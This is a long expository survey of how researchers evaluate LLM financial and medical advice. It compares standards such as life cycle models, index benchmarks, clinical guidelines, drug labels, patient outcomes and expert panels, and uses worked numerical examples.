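Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that exact recommendations depend on how an economist sets up the life cycle model. They base their favourable verdict on principles that hold across standard versions of the model, such as owning diversified shares and building a savings buffer. The criticisms of the AI advice need more careful interpretation than this verdict does.

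Whether the advice counts as too patient depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The life cycle model gives no value to leaving money to heirs, so any parent who wants to leave an inheritance will look too patient. The researchers consider this explanation but note that respondents rarely mentioned bequests. The model covers risks to pay, jobs, investment returns and lifespan, but not large medical or care bills, which are another reason to spend savings slowly. The researchers also suggest that high savings targets could make up for people's failure to meet them. If a client saves only half of what an adviser recommends, a target of twice the optimum produces the right amount.

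Many financial planners use a rule of withdrawing 4% of savings a year, and Quartz reports on a 2026 study by Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini in which most of seven AI tools followed it. An evaluator who judged advice by the 4% rule would approve of low withdrawals that are much too frugal under the life cycle model.

How much to hold in shares depends on how much they will earn. Choukhmane and colleagues assume that shares earn 6.4% a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. By the mean-variance formula, an investor with γ = 5 should then hold 0.064 / (5 × 0.04), or 32% of wealth, in shares. In life cycle theory, wealth includes future wages. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $200,000 today, and the wages are as safe as bonds. The worker should hold 32% of $300,000, or $96,000, in shares, which is 96% of the savings. As people age, they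 have fewer wages to come and more savings, so the percentage of savings to hold in shares falls. This is the usual argument for holding fewer shares later in life.

If shares earn 4% more than the safe asset, the same worker should hold 20% of the $300,000 in shares, or 60% of the savings. An assistant's recommendation of 65% is 5 points too high under this forecast but 31 points too low under the 6.4% forecast. The 6.4% figure comes from American returns between 1925 and 2006, and nobody knows whether future returns will match it.

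Choukhmane and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating γ from the advice instead of fixing it beforehand. But by the same formula, assuming a 4% premium would lower their estimate from 5.3 to about 3.3, so the same advice would seem to suit a less risk-averse client.

GPT-5.2 recommended fairly low holdings of shares at 25 and higher holdings by 45. The life cycle model could not reproduce this pattern with any preferences the researchers tried. The mismatch depends partly on the assumption that wages do not fall when the stock market does. If wages do fall with the market, they are less like a bond, and a young worker has a reason to hold fewer shares.

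The failure to rebalance is harder to excuse. The optimum keeps a steady mix partly because the life cycle model assumes that people's tolerance for risk does not change with their wealth. Someone who tolerates more risk as they get richer could reasonably skip some rebalancing after gains. That would justify some drift for some clients, but there are probably few for whom the right mix is always the one that market movements produce.

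The advice on job loss is the hardest to defend. Accessible savings, usually an emergency fund, came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers. It makes little sense to tell people to build a fund for emergencies and then to halve their spending when an emergency comes, whatever their β. The result was nearly the same when the researchers supplied the full figures and asked directly for dollar amounts.

### A world index or an American one

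*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) reached a much harsher verdict using a world index fund as the benchmark. The study asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for fictional clients aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high appetite for risk. Each chatbot was asked ten times about each client, and the resulting 270 portfolios were compared with Vanguard's Total World Stock fund. American shares made up over 93% of the recommended shareholdings but 59% of the fund. The portfolios were also more concentrated in particular industries and had higher fees than the fund, and over half of the money went into individual shares or actively managed funds.

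The main experiment used early LLMs. Winder and colleagues found similar problems in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those are now old too, so the percentages may not describe current assistants. The study still shows how much the verdict on AI advice depends on the index.

A world index is a reasonable standard for an investor with no special reason to prefer one country. An American might have such reasons, for example because they will spend their savings in dollars. In the life cycle study, the "diversified" fund is an index of the American stock market, so an all-American portfolio could not count as an error. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O’Doherty (2024), in *Beyond the Status Quo*, recommend the opposite, with only a third of a saver's money in domestic shares and the rest abroad. An earlier version of *Beyond the Status Quo* recommended an even split. For an American client, a portfolio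 with 93% of its shares in American companies would score as follows:

| Standard | American shares under the standard | Advice minus standard |
|---|---|---|
| American market index | 100% | −7 points |
| World index | 59% | +34 points |
| Even split between home and abroad | 50% | +43 points |
| One third at home | 33% | +60 points |

The prompts did not say where the client lived, so the LLMs could not know whether American shares were domestic or foreign.

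The world fund is also an odd standard for cautious clients, because it holds only shares. Winder and colleagues used it for everyone, including 50-year-olds who wanted little risk. Copilot put over 46% of the most cautious clients' money into government bond funds. The researchers counted this as greater concentration in one sector, although many advisers would call it a sensible response to the request.

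The portfolios looked better when judged by their results over the following 18 months. The ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios had Sharpe ratios that did not differ significantly from the world fund's, while Copilot's were worse. Winder and colleagues plausibly attribute the good results to a boom in technology shares, and 18 months is far too short to show that a portfolio is sound. Still, an evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have passed two of the three LLMs that failed when judged by their holdings.

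*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, an early study from 2023, also found that an LLM favoured domestic investments. But it judged the advice suitable, partly because the LLM's portfolios' past performance, adjusted for risk, was on par with that of a professionally managed portfolio.

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) used human advisers as the standard instead, and made a different criticism, that the LLMs were too cautious. The researchers asked 190 private-bank advisers to choose among seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional clients. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. Given only the client's details, ChatGPT chose portfolios 0.19 steps safer on average, and Gemini 1.15 steps safer. Under the researchers' assumptions, each step safer lowers the client's annual return by about one percentage point. But advisers who held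 more shares themselves tended to put clients in riskier portfolios, so some of the gap could reflect a fault in the standard.

The same advice can fairly be called both too cautious and too risky. Baeckström and Matkovskyy measured the overall level of risk, while Winder and colleagues mostly measured how narrowly the money was spread. A portfolio with 30% in shares, all of them in American technology companies, could be too cautious by the first measure and too risky by the second.

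### A single correct portfolio

An evaluator can avoid arguing about clients by asking questions with a mathematical answer. For *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Cho and Kim (2026) wrote software to generate 9,500 multiple-choice questions of this kind. Each question specifies a goal, a list of funds and a period, for example minimising volatility with three funds between January 2020 and December 2024. An optimiser finds the portfolio that best meets the goal, and the software adds three wrong options, so random guessing would score 25%.

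| Goal | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | 92% | 68% | 47% |
| Highest return | 68% | 79% | 28% |
| Highest Sharpe ratio | 10% | 10% | 1% |

These LLMs date from 2024 and had no optimisation software in the test. The low-variance scores suggest that GPT-4o could identify which funds and combinations were less volatile. This ability is useful in an adviser, and a test with a definite answer is a good way to check it.

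Cho and Kim attribute the scores on the Sharpe ratio to the difficulty of weighing return, risk and correlation together. But an LLM that guessed because the questions were too hard would get about a quarter of them right. Llama's score of 1% means that it kept choosing some other kind of portfolio, or that something was wrong with the questions. One possible explanation is that the portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio in a particular period often looks lopsided, and the LLMs preferred options that looked balanced. If so, they were applying a rule that often works well when nobody knows the returns in advance.

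The benchmark's correct answers are portfolios optimized in hindsight, so it cannot show whether an LLM would give good advice about the next five years. It also doesn't test the choice of goal, which is a large part of an adviser's job. Some wrong options came within 25% of the best possible result, but an LLM that chose one got the same mark as one that chose a terrible portfolio.

### Experts disagree about the ideal

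Popular financial advice often conflicts with academic theory, and the theory is not always better. *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (Choi, 2022) compares the fifty most popular personal finance books with the recommendations of economic models. Choi found fallacies in the books, but also found that they allow for readers' limited willpower and give rules that ordinary people can work out for themselves, which the models usually do not.

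This also affects the verdict on GPT-5.2's tendency to recommend round numbers. In the life cycle study, 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the recommended amounts were multiples of $5,000. The optimum doesn't cluster this way because it changes smoothly with a person's circumstances. But a saver can remember "save 10%" and notice when they have failed to do it. An evaluator who cares about what people will do may therefore prefer a round number to a more accurate one that savers will ignore.

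Academics also disagree, including about whether savers should hold bonds at all. The conventional advice is to mix shares and bonds and to move towards bonds with age. Target-date funds do this automatically. They are the default in 98% of employer plans, according to *A Critical Assessment of Investment Advice* (2024), a set of slides by Anarkulova and colleagues. American rules on default investments also describe a mix of shares and bonds based on the saver's age.

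Anarkulova and colleagues argue that this is a costly mistake. In their calculations, savers do best by holding domestic and international shares throughout life, with no bonds or cash. Savers in target-date funds would need 61% more money at retirement to do as well.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each model treats bonds and the relationship between returns in different years. In the model that Choukhmane and colleagues used, the safe asset earns 2% above inflation every year, and each year's return on shares is independent of the last. Anarkulova and colleagues instead use a block bootstrap, which builds simulated lifetimes from whole stretches of past returns. This preserves long spells of inflation that erode the value of bonds, as well as any tendency for shares to recover after a fall. Bonds look less safe under these assumptions, and foreign shares largely replace them as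 a way to spread risk.

The proposal has met resistance. Early Retirement Now's *100% Stocks for the Long Run?* (2024) accepts that shares suit long-term investors but doubts that holding only shares will reliably beat a mix of shares and bonds. Rational Reminder's *Episode 350*, a podcast interview with Cederburg, says that earlier conversations about the work caused the show's most heated listener debates, and covers later changes to the paper. An evaluator who had graded advice against the earlier version's even split would have had to regrade all of it.

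Willpower also affects which portfolio is best for a saver. A portfolio of only shares can lose half its value in a crash, and a saver who then sells may end up worse off than one who held some bonds and stayed calm. An optimum calculated on the assumption that people never panic could therefore be bad advice for a saver who would sell in a crash.

GPT-5.2's advice to hold about 65% in shares, and less after age 45, is fairly conventional by the standard of target-date funds. If Anarkulova and colleagues are right, 65% is about 35 percentage points too low, and reducing it with age, which Choukhmane and colleagues count in the advice's favour, is also a mistake.

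### Too much money in a few shares

Some advice does badly by any of these ideals. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) uses share recommendations collected daily from several LLMs since August 2025. It found that the LLMs recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose share prices had been rising, and chose companies mainly by how much media attention they received.

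According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, ChatGPT 5.0 chose about twenty stocks and put 18–20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a median of 4.5 stocks. Chip companies made up 41% of the AI portfolios on average. The companies the LLMs picked had appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT's portfolio became even more concentrated over time.

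A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose that the whole market has a standard deviation of 20% and is expected to earn 6% more than cash. Each share moves with the market on average but also has independent risk of its own, with a standard deviation of 40%. The portfolio's variance is then

0.20² + 0.40² × (sum of the squared weights).

The expected return is the same for every portfolio, so extra variance brings no reward.

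| Portfolio | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index | 20% | 0.30 |
| 20 shares, 5% in each | 22% | 0.27 |
| 20 shares, 20% in one and the rest equal | 23% | 0.26 |
| 4 shares, 25% in each | 28% | 0.21 |

The four-share portfolio loses about 30% of the index's reward for risk. The third portfolio loses about 12%, but this understates the loss for the real portfolios because chip companies tend to rise and fall together.

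The life cycle optimum holds no individual shares. An American index, a world index and the all-share portfolio of Anarkulova and colleagues spread money across far more companies. Even the 1/N rule, applied to ChatGPT's own list of about twenty shares, would put only about 5% in Nvidia. The exception is a standard that uses hindsight. For example, the correct answer to Cho and Kim's questions about the highest return can be to put as much as possible in whichever fund did best.

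An adviser who can pick winners has good reason to concentrate a portfolio. The AI portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points over six months. When Carlin and colleagues compared each share with companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Six months is too short to rule out skill, but the result gives a household little reason to take the extra risk of concentration.

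The wording of the request probably matters a great deal. Carlin and colleagues asked for shares that would beat a market index over a year, or for active management of an existing portfolio. Recommending the index itself would not answer the first request. When Choukhmane and colleagues used messages from ordinary people, GPT-5.2 put most of the money it recommended for risky assets into diversified funds. Even people who held individual shares had only 2–3% of their savings in them on average. Ross and Lo also found moderately diversified portfolios, although these varied little between clients. However, the life cycle study's instructions for classifying investments counted exchange-traded funds as diversified, even though such a fund can hold only chip companies.

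## Medical guidelines, drug labels and patient outcomes as standards

Medical societies and health authorities publish guidelines on how to treat particular conditions, so doctors have many official answers to consult, while savers have few about their own portfolios. Evaluators of medical AI rely heavily on these guidelines. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined 789 studies that at least nominally tested LLMs on treatment. In 702 of them, the correct answers came from guidelines or human opinion rather than from what happened to patients.

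### From evidence to an answer key

The panel that writes a guideline gathers the published studies on a question, grades how reliable they are and agrees on recommendations. The American Heart Association gives each recommendation two grades, one for the evidence and one for the strength of the advice. The evidence grades are:

| Grade | Basis |
|---|---|
| A | Strong evidence from trials |
| B-R | At least one well-designed randomised trial |
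| B-NR | Well-designed studies without randomisation |
| C-LD | Limited or low-quality studies |
| C-EO | Expert opinion, where research is sparse |

Advice is graded by strength. Class 1 is for treatments that doctors should give, classes 2a and 2b are weaker recommendations, and class 3 is for treatments that do no good or cause harm. A panel can give strong advice on weak evidence, for example if a treatment is so plainly necessary that nobody would run a trial that withheld it.

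To test a model, an evaluator has to turn this prose into questions and answers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) automates this for *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that summarises guidelines and research for practising doctors. An LLM first converts the treatment advice for each condition into a decision tree. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, an unstable patient on one branch gets an immediate electric shock, and a stable patient on another gets drugs that slow the heart and prevent clots. The LLM then writes fictional patient cases for individual branches, and automated checks compare each case with the source.

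The model under test reads about the patient and writes a plan, which another LLM scores from 1 to 4. A plan scores 4 if it matches the recommendation or offers an appropriate alternative, 3 if it is safe but not ideal, 2 if it has a clinically significant gap, and 1 if it is dangerous. Bergamaschi and colleagues report adherence, the proportion of plans that score 4. The grading LLM and physicians gave the same score to 178 of 200 AI-written plans.

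This scale measures how serious a departure is, but not how strong the evidence for the recommendation was. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, made most of its errors where the evidence was weak. It answered 94% of questions about American Heart Association recommendations correctly. Of its 158 errors, 81 concerned recommendations based on limited data, 20 concerned those based on expert opinion, and only 3 concerned those with grade A evidence. When the errors were grouped by the strength of the recommendation, 115 fell in class 2b, the weakest kind of positive advice.

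These are counts rather than error rates, so part of the pattern could arise because guidelines contain more weakly supported recommendations than strongly supported ones. But the clustering affects how an evaluator should read a score. An answer that contradicts several large trials is very probably wrong, but if it contradicts only one panel's expert opinion, a later study could support either the answer or the panel.

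### When the guideline changes

A key can go out of date even if nothing about the patient changes. One of Bergamaschi and colleagues' scenarios describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure. American guidance recommends medication for such patients only if their risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years is high enough. In 2025 a new guideline changed both the calculator and the threshold:

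| | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The man's ten-year risk | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| Threshold for medication | 10% | 7.5% |
| Correct answer | Changes in lifestyle only | Changes in lifestyle and medication |

The new calculator makes no difference here, because 8.1% and 8.4% both lie between the two thresholds. A model that recommends medication is wrong under the old threshold and right under the new one.

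Setting a treatment threshold takes a value judgement as well as evidence. Suppose medication cuts the risk by a quarter. For people at 10% risk, it prevents 2.5 cases per 100 people over ten years, so 40 people have to take it for one to benefit. At 7.5% risk, the figure is 53, and at this man's risk it is 48. Better trial estimates of how much the medication reduces risk are a good reason to move a threshold, but trials can't establish whether sparing one person an illness justifies 53 people taking tablets for ten years, with the cost and side effects involved.

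The new threshold also took time to reach the answer key. Bergamaschi and colleagues found the change by comparing the reference work's December 2025 and September 2026 American editions, so the older edition apparently still had the old threshold after the new guideline had come out. Between those editions, 140 topics changed in clinically important ways, about 40% of the American topics in the study. Seven Gemini models followed the updated advice 71% of the time on average. Giving them the new text raised this rate by 15 percentage points, while giving them the old text lowered it to well below the original rate.

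For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from differences between old and new guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. An evaluator using an older answer key would have marked those outdated answers correct. The models did worse on more recent guidelines, but their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at the date when their training data ended. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model knows every guideline published before that date.

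### When guidelines differ between countries

Bergamaschi and colleagues also wrote 731 scenarios for which the reference work's American and international editions give different advice. The international edition draws on guidelines from many countries, including the United States, but for some topics it relies mainly on British and European ones. In one scenario, a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. American guidelines recommend a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with this kind of diabetes. The international edition follows British guidance, under which doctors routinely offer a statin only if the risk is 10% or more. A model that recommends a statin for her is therefore correct by American guidelines but not by British ones.

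The prompts stated the patient's region, but the Gemini models still scored an average of 11 points higher on the American versions of the scenarios. Supplying the correct edition reduced the gap to about 5 points.

Earlier models leaned even further towards American advice. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China on 30 situations in which American advice on scans conflicted with advice from France, the United Kingdom, Canada or a European society. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding before treatment to dissolve a clot, while French ones favour an early MRI scan to help establish the cause. When not told which country's guideline to use, each model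 gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. Each would therefore have scored 90% against the American guidelines and at most 10% against the competing ones.

Bazerbachi and colleagues call this a bias towards American guidelines. An American answer is not necessarily wrong if the question names no country, but it is a poor guess when the question is in French. The models gave the American answer to 24 to 26 of the 30 questions in French.

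In another of their tests, the prompt named the guideline that the model should follow, which leaves less room for dispute about the right standard. The models still gave the correct answer for only 30–37% of the non-American guidelines, compared with 77–87% of the American ones. When the researchers attached the guideline itself, accuracy on the non-American ones rose to 80–90%.

Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, could find no national guideline in Georgia on antibiotics for dental patients, so they used mainly Scottish guidance as their standard, along with some American guidance. They put 20 cases to the free versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in both English and Georgian. In English, 57 of 60 answers fully matched this guidance, compared with 46 of 60 in Georgian.

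The main difference was in the choice of antibiotic. Nine Georgian answers recommended a broader treatment than the key accepted, eight of them co-amoxiclav. The Scottish guidance restricts broad antibiotics to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but the researchers note that co-amoxiclav is a common first choice in many countries. They acknowledge that their choice of a British standard shaped the result. Accepting the nine treatments would raise the Georgian score to 54 out of 60 and reduce the gap to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The choice of standard doesn't explain why the same models recommended narrower antibiotics for the same patients in English, but whether the Georgian advice was worse depends on which standard is right.

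Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a match. Half of the dental cases involved patients who did not need an antibiotic. In 48 of the 60 answers about them, the model advised against starting one but offered a back-up prescription in case the patient got worse. Alkhanishvili and colleagues counted this as agreement, so the models' decisions about whether to prescribe matched the key every time. If they had counted any offer of a prescription as a mismatch, only 12 of the 60 would have matched. The estimated gap between the languages ranged from 8.3 to 20 points as they refined the scoring, according to their published log of such choices.

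### When doctors depart from the guideline

Advice can match a guideline and still seem wrong to doctors. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, studied intensive care patients at risk of needing a breathing tube. Doctors can often try a less invasive treatment first, either high-flow oxygen through the nose or ventilation through a mask. A statistical model recommended one of the two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the recommendation against guidelines and changed it if necessary. Three specialists reviewed 20 cases and found that 19 of the final recommendations (95%) matched the guidelines, but they agreed overall with only 13 (65%).

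Some patients had conditions that can make a mask dangerous, such as vomiting blood or confusion. The researchers gave the model a summary of the guidelines and left most such dangers for doctors to check at the bedside, so part of the disagreement may come from how they turned the guidelines into instructions. In other cases either treatment was acceptable, and the specialists did not always agree. The researchers also chose varied and difficult cases, so the 30-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary patients.

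Teams of specialists also depart from guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with a German hospital's tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide together how to treat each patient. ChatGPT's advice after surgery and the board's each fully matched German guidelines in 21 of 30 cases. Both matched in 17 cases, only one of them in 8, and neither in 5. ChatGPT matched the guidelines for all ten patients with stage I cancer but for neither of the two with stage IV cancer.

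A concordance score counts all departures from the guideline alike, so the equal scores do not show that ChatGPT's judgement was as good as the board's. A board might depart from the guideline because a patient is too frail for chemotherapy, and a model might do so because it has misinterpreted the guideline. Krollmann and colleagues also point out that guidelines sometimes allow either chemotherapy or monitoring, so two different recommendations can both follow the guideline.

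Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 of their scenarios. Only 50.5% of the plans fully adhered to the reference work. This rose to 70% after the physicians saw advice from an AI model, although some of the gain may have come from having a second look. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, and only 2% of the physicians' plans fell into the dangerous category, so it doesn't follow that half of the original plans were bad. Physicians also write short notes and save some tests for later visits, while a model can easily list every possible test. The scoring penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests, so it favours the model's style.

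### The case against labels and guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid argue that evaluators should stop treating these documents as ground truth. Their clearest example is the drug label, a regulator-approved document listing a drug's permitted uses, doses and risks. Labels are convenient for building benchmarks because they are free and detailed. But their legal purpose is to limit how companies market a drug, and they do not cover unapproved uses, which are common in medicine and make up 30–80% of all prescriptions in some fields.

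To show the danger, Kaul and Khurshid used a published case of a 28-year-old woman who had nine hospital admissions in a year for an inflamed pancreas. She carried a variant of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that acts on the protein this gene produces, and the inflammation went away.

Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question with "effective, with low certainty" as the correct answer. They then marked "ineffective" as correct and ran the question through the two automated accuracy checks used for RxQA, a benchmark built from drug labels. The false answer passed both checks, in which an LLM reads the label and judges whether the marked answer is right and the others are wrong. When they attached the published case, the LLM chose the correct answer. It also correctly rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient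 whose illness seemed to come from alcohol, so the original mistake probably came from the label rather than poor reasoning.

The example shows that a label is a poor source for questions about unapproved uses, because a use missing from the label is not evidence that the drug fails. However, a single recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, especially for an illness that comes and goes. We also can't tell from the example how many of the benchmark's actual questions are wrong, and pharmacists checked those questions as well.

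Their main example against guidelines is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling. She also took furosemide, which reduces swelling but lowers potassium, and a potassium supplement. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which one drug treats the side effects of another. She often didn't take her medicines as prescribed.

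OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. The patient's doctor instead replaced diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily version. This treated both her heart condition and the swelling. Guidelines usually describe how to treat a condition, and give doctors much less help with undoing earlier treatment. A grader working only from a heart failure guideline could have preferred the OpenEvidence plan. But the guideline did not prevent the model from recognising a side effect, so this example also shows poor reasoning by the model.

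Kaul and Khurshid add that large studies find doctors following guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Some departures come from ignorance or outdated training. But one study found that doctors may follow guidelines less when they treat their own relatives, which suggests that some departures are deliberate. An evaluator who treats the guideline as the best possible answer will mark down any model that improves on it.

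Kaul and Khurshid propose using actual treatment outcomes instead. Developers would train models on long-term patient records, and evaluators would test whether the models can predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, researchers could use records to imitate one, which is called target trial emulation. Among 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, they found only 16 that offered a reusable test of treatment with real outcomes.

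### Judging advice by what happens to patients

One patient's outcome is very weak evidence of whether the advice was good, even though outcomes seem like the natural standard because treatment is meant to make people better. If the 57-year-old man takes medication and stays healthy for ten years, the advice will appear to have worked. But with a risk of 8.4%, he had about a 92% chance of staying healthy without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if he had made the other choice.

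Evaluators can compare groups of patients instead, but doctors do not choose treatments at random. In the following invented example, a mask reduces deaths by a quarter among both severely ill and less ill patients, and doctors give it mainly to the severely ill:

| | Mask | Nasal oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60 of 160 die (37.5%) | 20 of 40 die (50%) |
| Less ill | 6 of 80 die (7.5%) | 72 of 720 die (10%) |
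| Everyone | 66 of 240 die (27.5%) | 92 of 760 die (12.1%) |

An evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the mask more than doubles the risk of death, and would criticise any model that recommended it. The evaluator can correct for this problem, called confounding, by comparing patients who are equally ill, but only if the records show how ill they were.

The study of breathing support illustrates the difficulty. When the final recommendation was nasal oxygen, 46 of the 188 patients who received it (24%) later needed a breathing tube, compared with 9 of the 17 who received a mask instead (53%). Doctors may have chosen the mask for those 17 because they could see that the patients were getting worse, which could make the recommendation look better than it was. The mask group is also so small that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 74%. After Lu and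 colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and measures of severity, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They acknowledge that some confounding may remain, and signs such as confusion or active bleeding are not readily available in the records.

Randomised trials deal with confounding by assigning treatments by chance, but they can be slow and expensive. Suppose again that medication reduces the man's ten-year risk by a quarter, from 8.4% to 6.3%. A trial would need to follow about 2,400 people like him in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the model that gave the advice would be obsolete long before the results arrived.

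Researchers could get a faster answer by measuring blood pressure after a few months. But an improvement in such a measure does not always lead to better health. Kaul and Khurshid themselves cite screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer, which proved less worthwhile than expected once randomised trials were complete.

Their proposal to predict past trials avoids the wait, but a model's training data may include the results, so evaluators would need trials that were not in that data. Trials usually report average effects and often exclude complicated patients, so a model could predict their results well and still give poor advice to the 87-year-old woman with five medicines. Kaul and Khurshid suggest using data on individual participants to study smaller groups, but estimates for individuals require stronger assumptions.

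Evaluators also have to decide which outcomes matter. In the breathing study, patients who received nasal oxygen when the original statistical model recommended it needed a breathing tube less often than those who did not receive it (25% against 34%), but they died or went into hospice care slightly more often (30% against 29%). The second difference is too small to mean much, but an evaluator who looked only at breathing tubes would have judged the model more favourably than one who looked only at deaths and hospice care. Counting hospice care as a failure is also a choice, because some dying patients want it. Health economists often combine length and quality of life into a single figure, but somebody still has to decide how much a year with a particular illness is worth.

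Better treatment plans may also not measurably improve health. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an AI system in primary care that improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days. Any benefit may have been too small or too slow for the trial to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high score for written plans as proof that patients will do better.

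### Why guidelines remain useful

The best defence of guidelines is that good ones are already based on evidence about outcomes. A panel that makes a grade A recommendation has examined randomised trials, so it can compare the treatments better than any single doctor can. For such recommendations, a guideline and an outcome-based standard should usually agree, and the guideline is available immediately. An outcome-based standard could add the most where the evidence for a guideline is weak, but often nobody has run a good trial on those questions, so the evaluator has only confounded patient records.

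Guidelines are also public and dated, so anyone can check an evaluator's answer key against them and object to it. They cover far more situations than a team of experts could write questions about. Bergamaschi and colleagues generated 32,621 scenarios from the American edition of one reference work, and can revise them when the advice changes. They defend the reference work as a shared baseline for evidence-based care, but accept that strict adherence to it is an imperfect measure of quality.

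This defence supports using guidelines more narrowly than many concordance studies do. If a model contradicts a strong recommendation based on good trials, and nothing about the patient explains the departure, the evaluator can reasonably call that an error. If the evidence is weak or the patient has several illnesses, a doctor should review the model's reasons before anyone marks the answer wrong. In either case, the evaluator needs to state which guideline and edition the answer key came from, and check that it applied in the patient's country at the time.

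## What agreement among experts does and does not show

When no guideline fits a question, or the guideline rests on weak evidence, evaluators often use an expert panel's answer as the reference standard. How much to trust that answer depends on who the experts are, how they combine their opinions and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### From opinions to an answer key

Medical researchers have long used panels to decide which patients have a disease when no single test can. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Of the 63 studies that gave the number of experts, 29 used two and 18 used three. Only 29 of the 81 explained what happened when the experts disagreed. Some called in another expert, and one counted the disease as absent. Overall, 83% of the 81 studies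 left out key information about how the panel worked.

When two experts disagree, a third can break the tie and supply an answer for the answer key, but this doesn't necessarily show which expert is right. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that the tie-breaker's answer is just one more opinion, because a different tie-breaker might have sided with the other expert.

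*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the tube between the ear and the throat, used a more careful arrangement, with six specialists in two panels of three. The panels read a summary of each patient's history, examination and hearing tests, and both assessed the same 20 patients so that the researchers could check whether the panels agreed. The researchers withheld the results of almost all the tests they were evaluating, because a panel that has seen a test's result is more likely to agree with it. For the same reason, an evaluator of AI advice should get the experts' own answers before showing them the model's.

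The simplest way to combine experts' answers is a majority vote. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single expert.

Experts can also discuss the case until they agree. Discussion lets one expert point out something the others missed, but it can let a confident member dominate. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, one panel member reported that not everyone had an equal share in the discussion, even though a facilitator was there to prevent this. The same paper cites evidence that voting after separate assessments is about as accurate as forcing a consensus and takes less time. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical second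 opinions from groups of AI agents, warns that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority.

### Inferring who is reliable

A majority vote treats every expert as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that instead estimates each expert's reliability from the ratings alone. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
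2. For each expert, count how often they gave each answer when the guessed truth was "yes" and when it was "no". This table is the expert's confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true answer, giving more weight to experts whose answers are more informative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, the model multiplies the overall frequency of an answer by each expert's probability of giving their rating if that answer were true. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, so their frequencies cancel out. One doctor, who is right 95% of the time, says "yes", and two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say "no". The weight for "yes" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152, and the weight for "no" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.152 / 0.170, or 89%, although the majority said "no".

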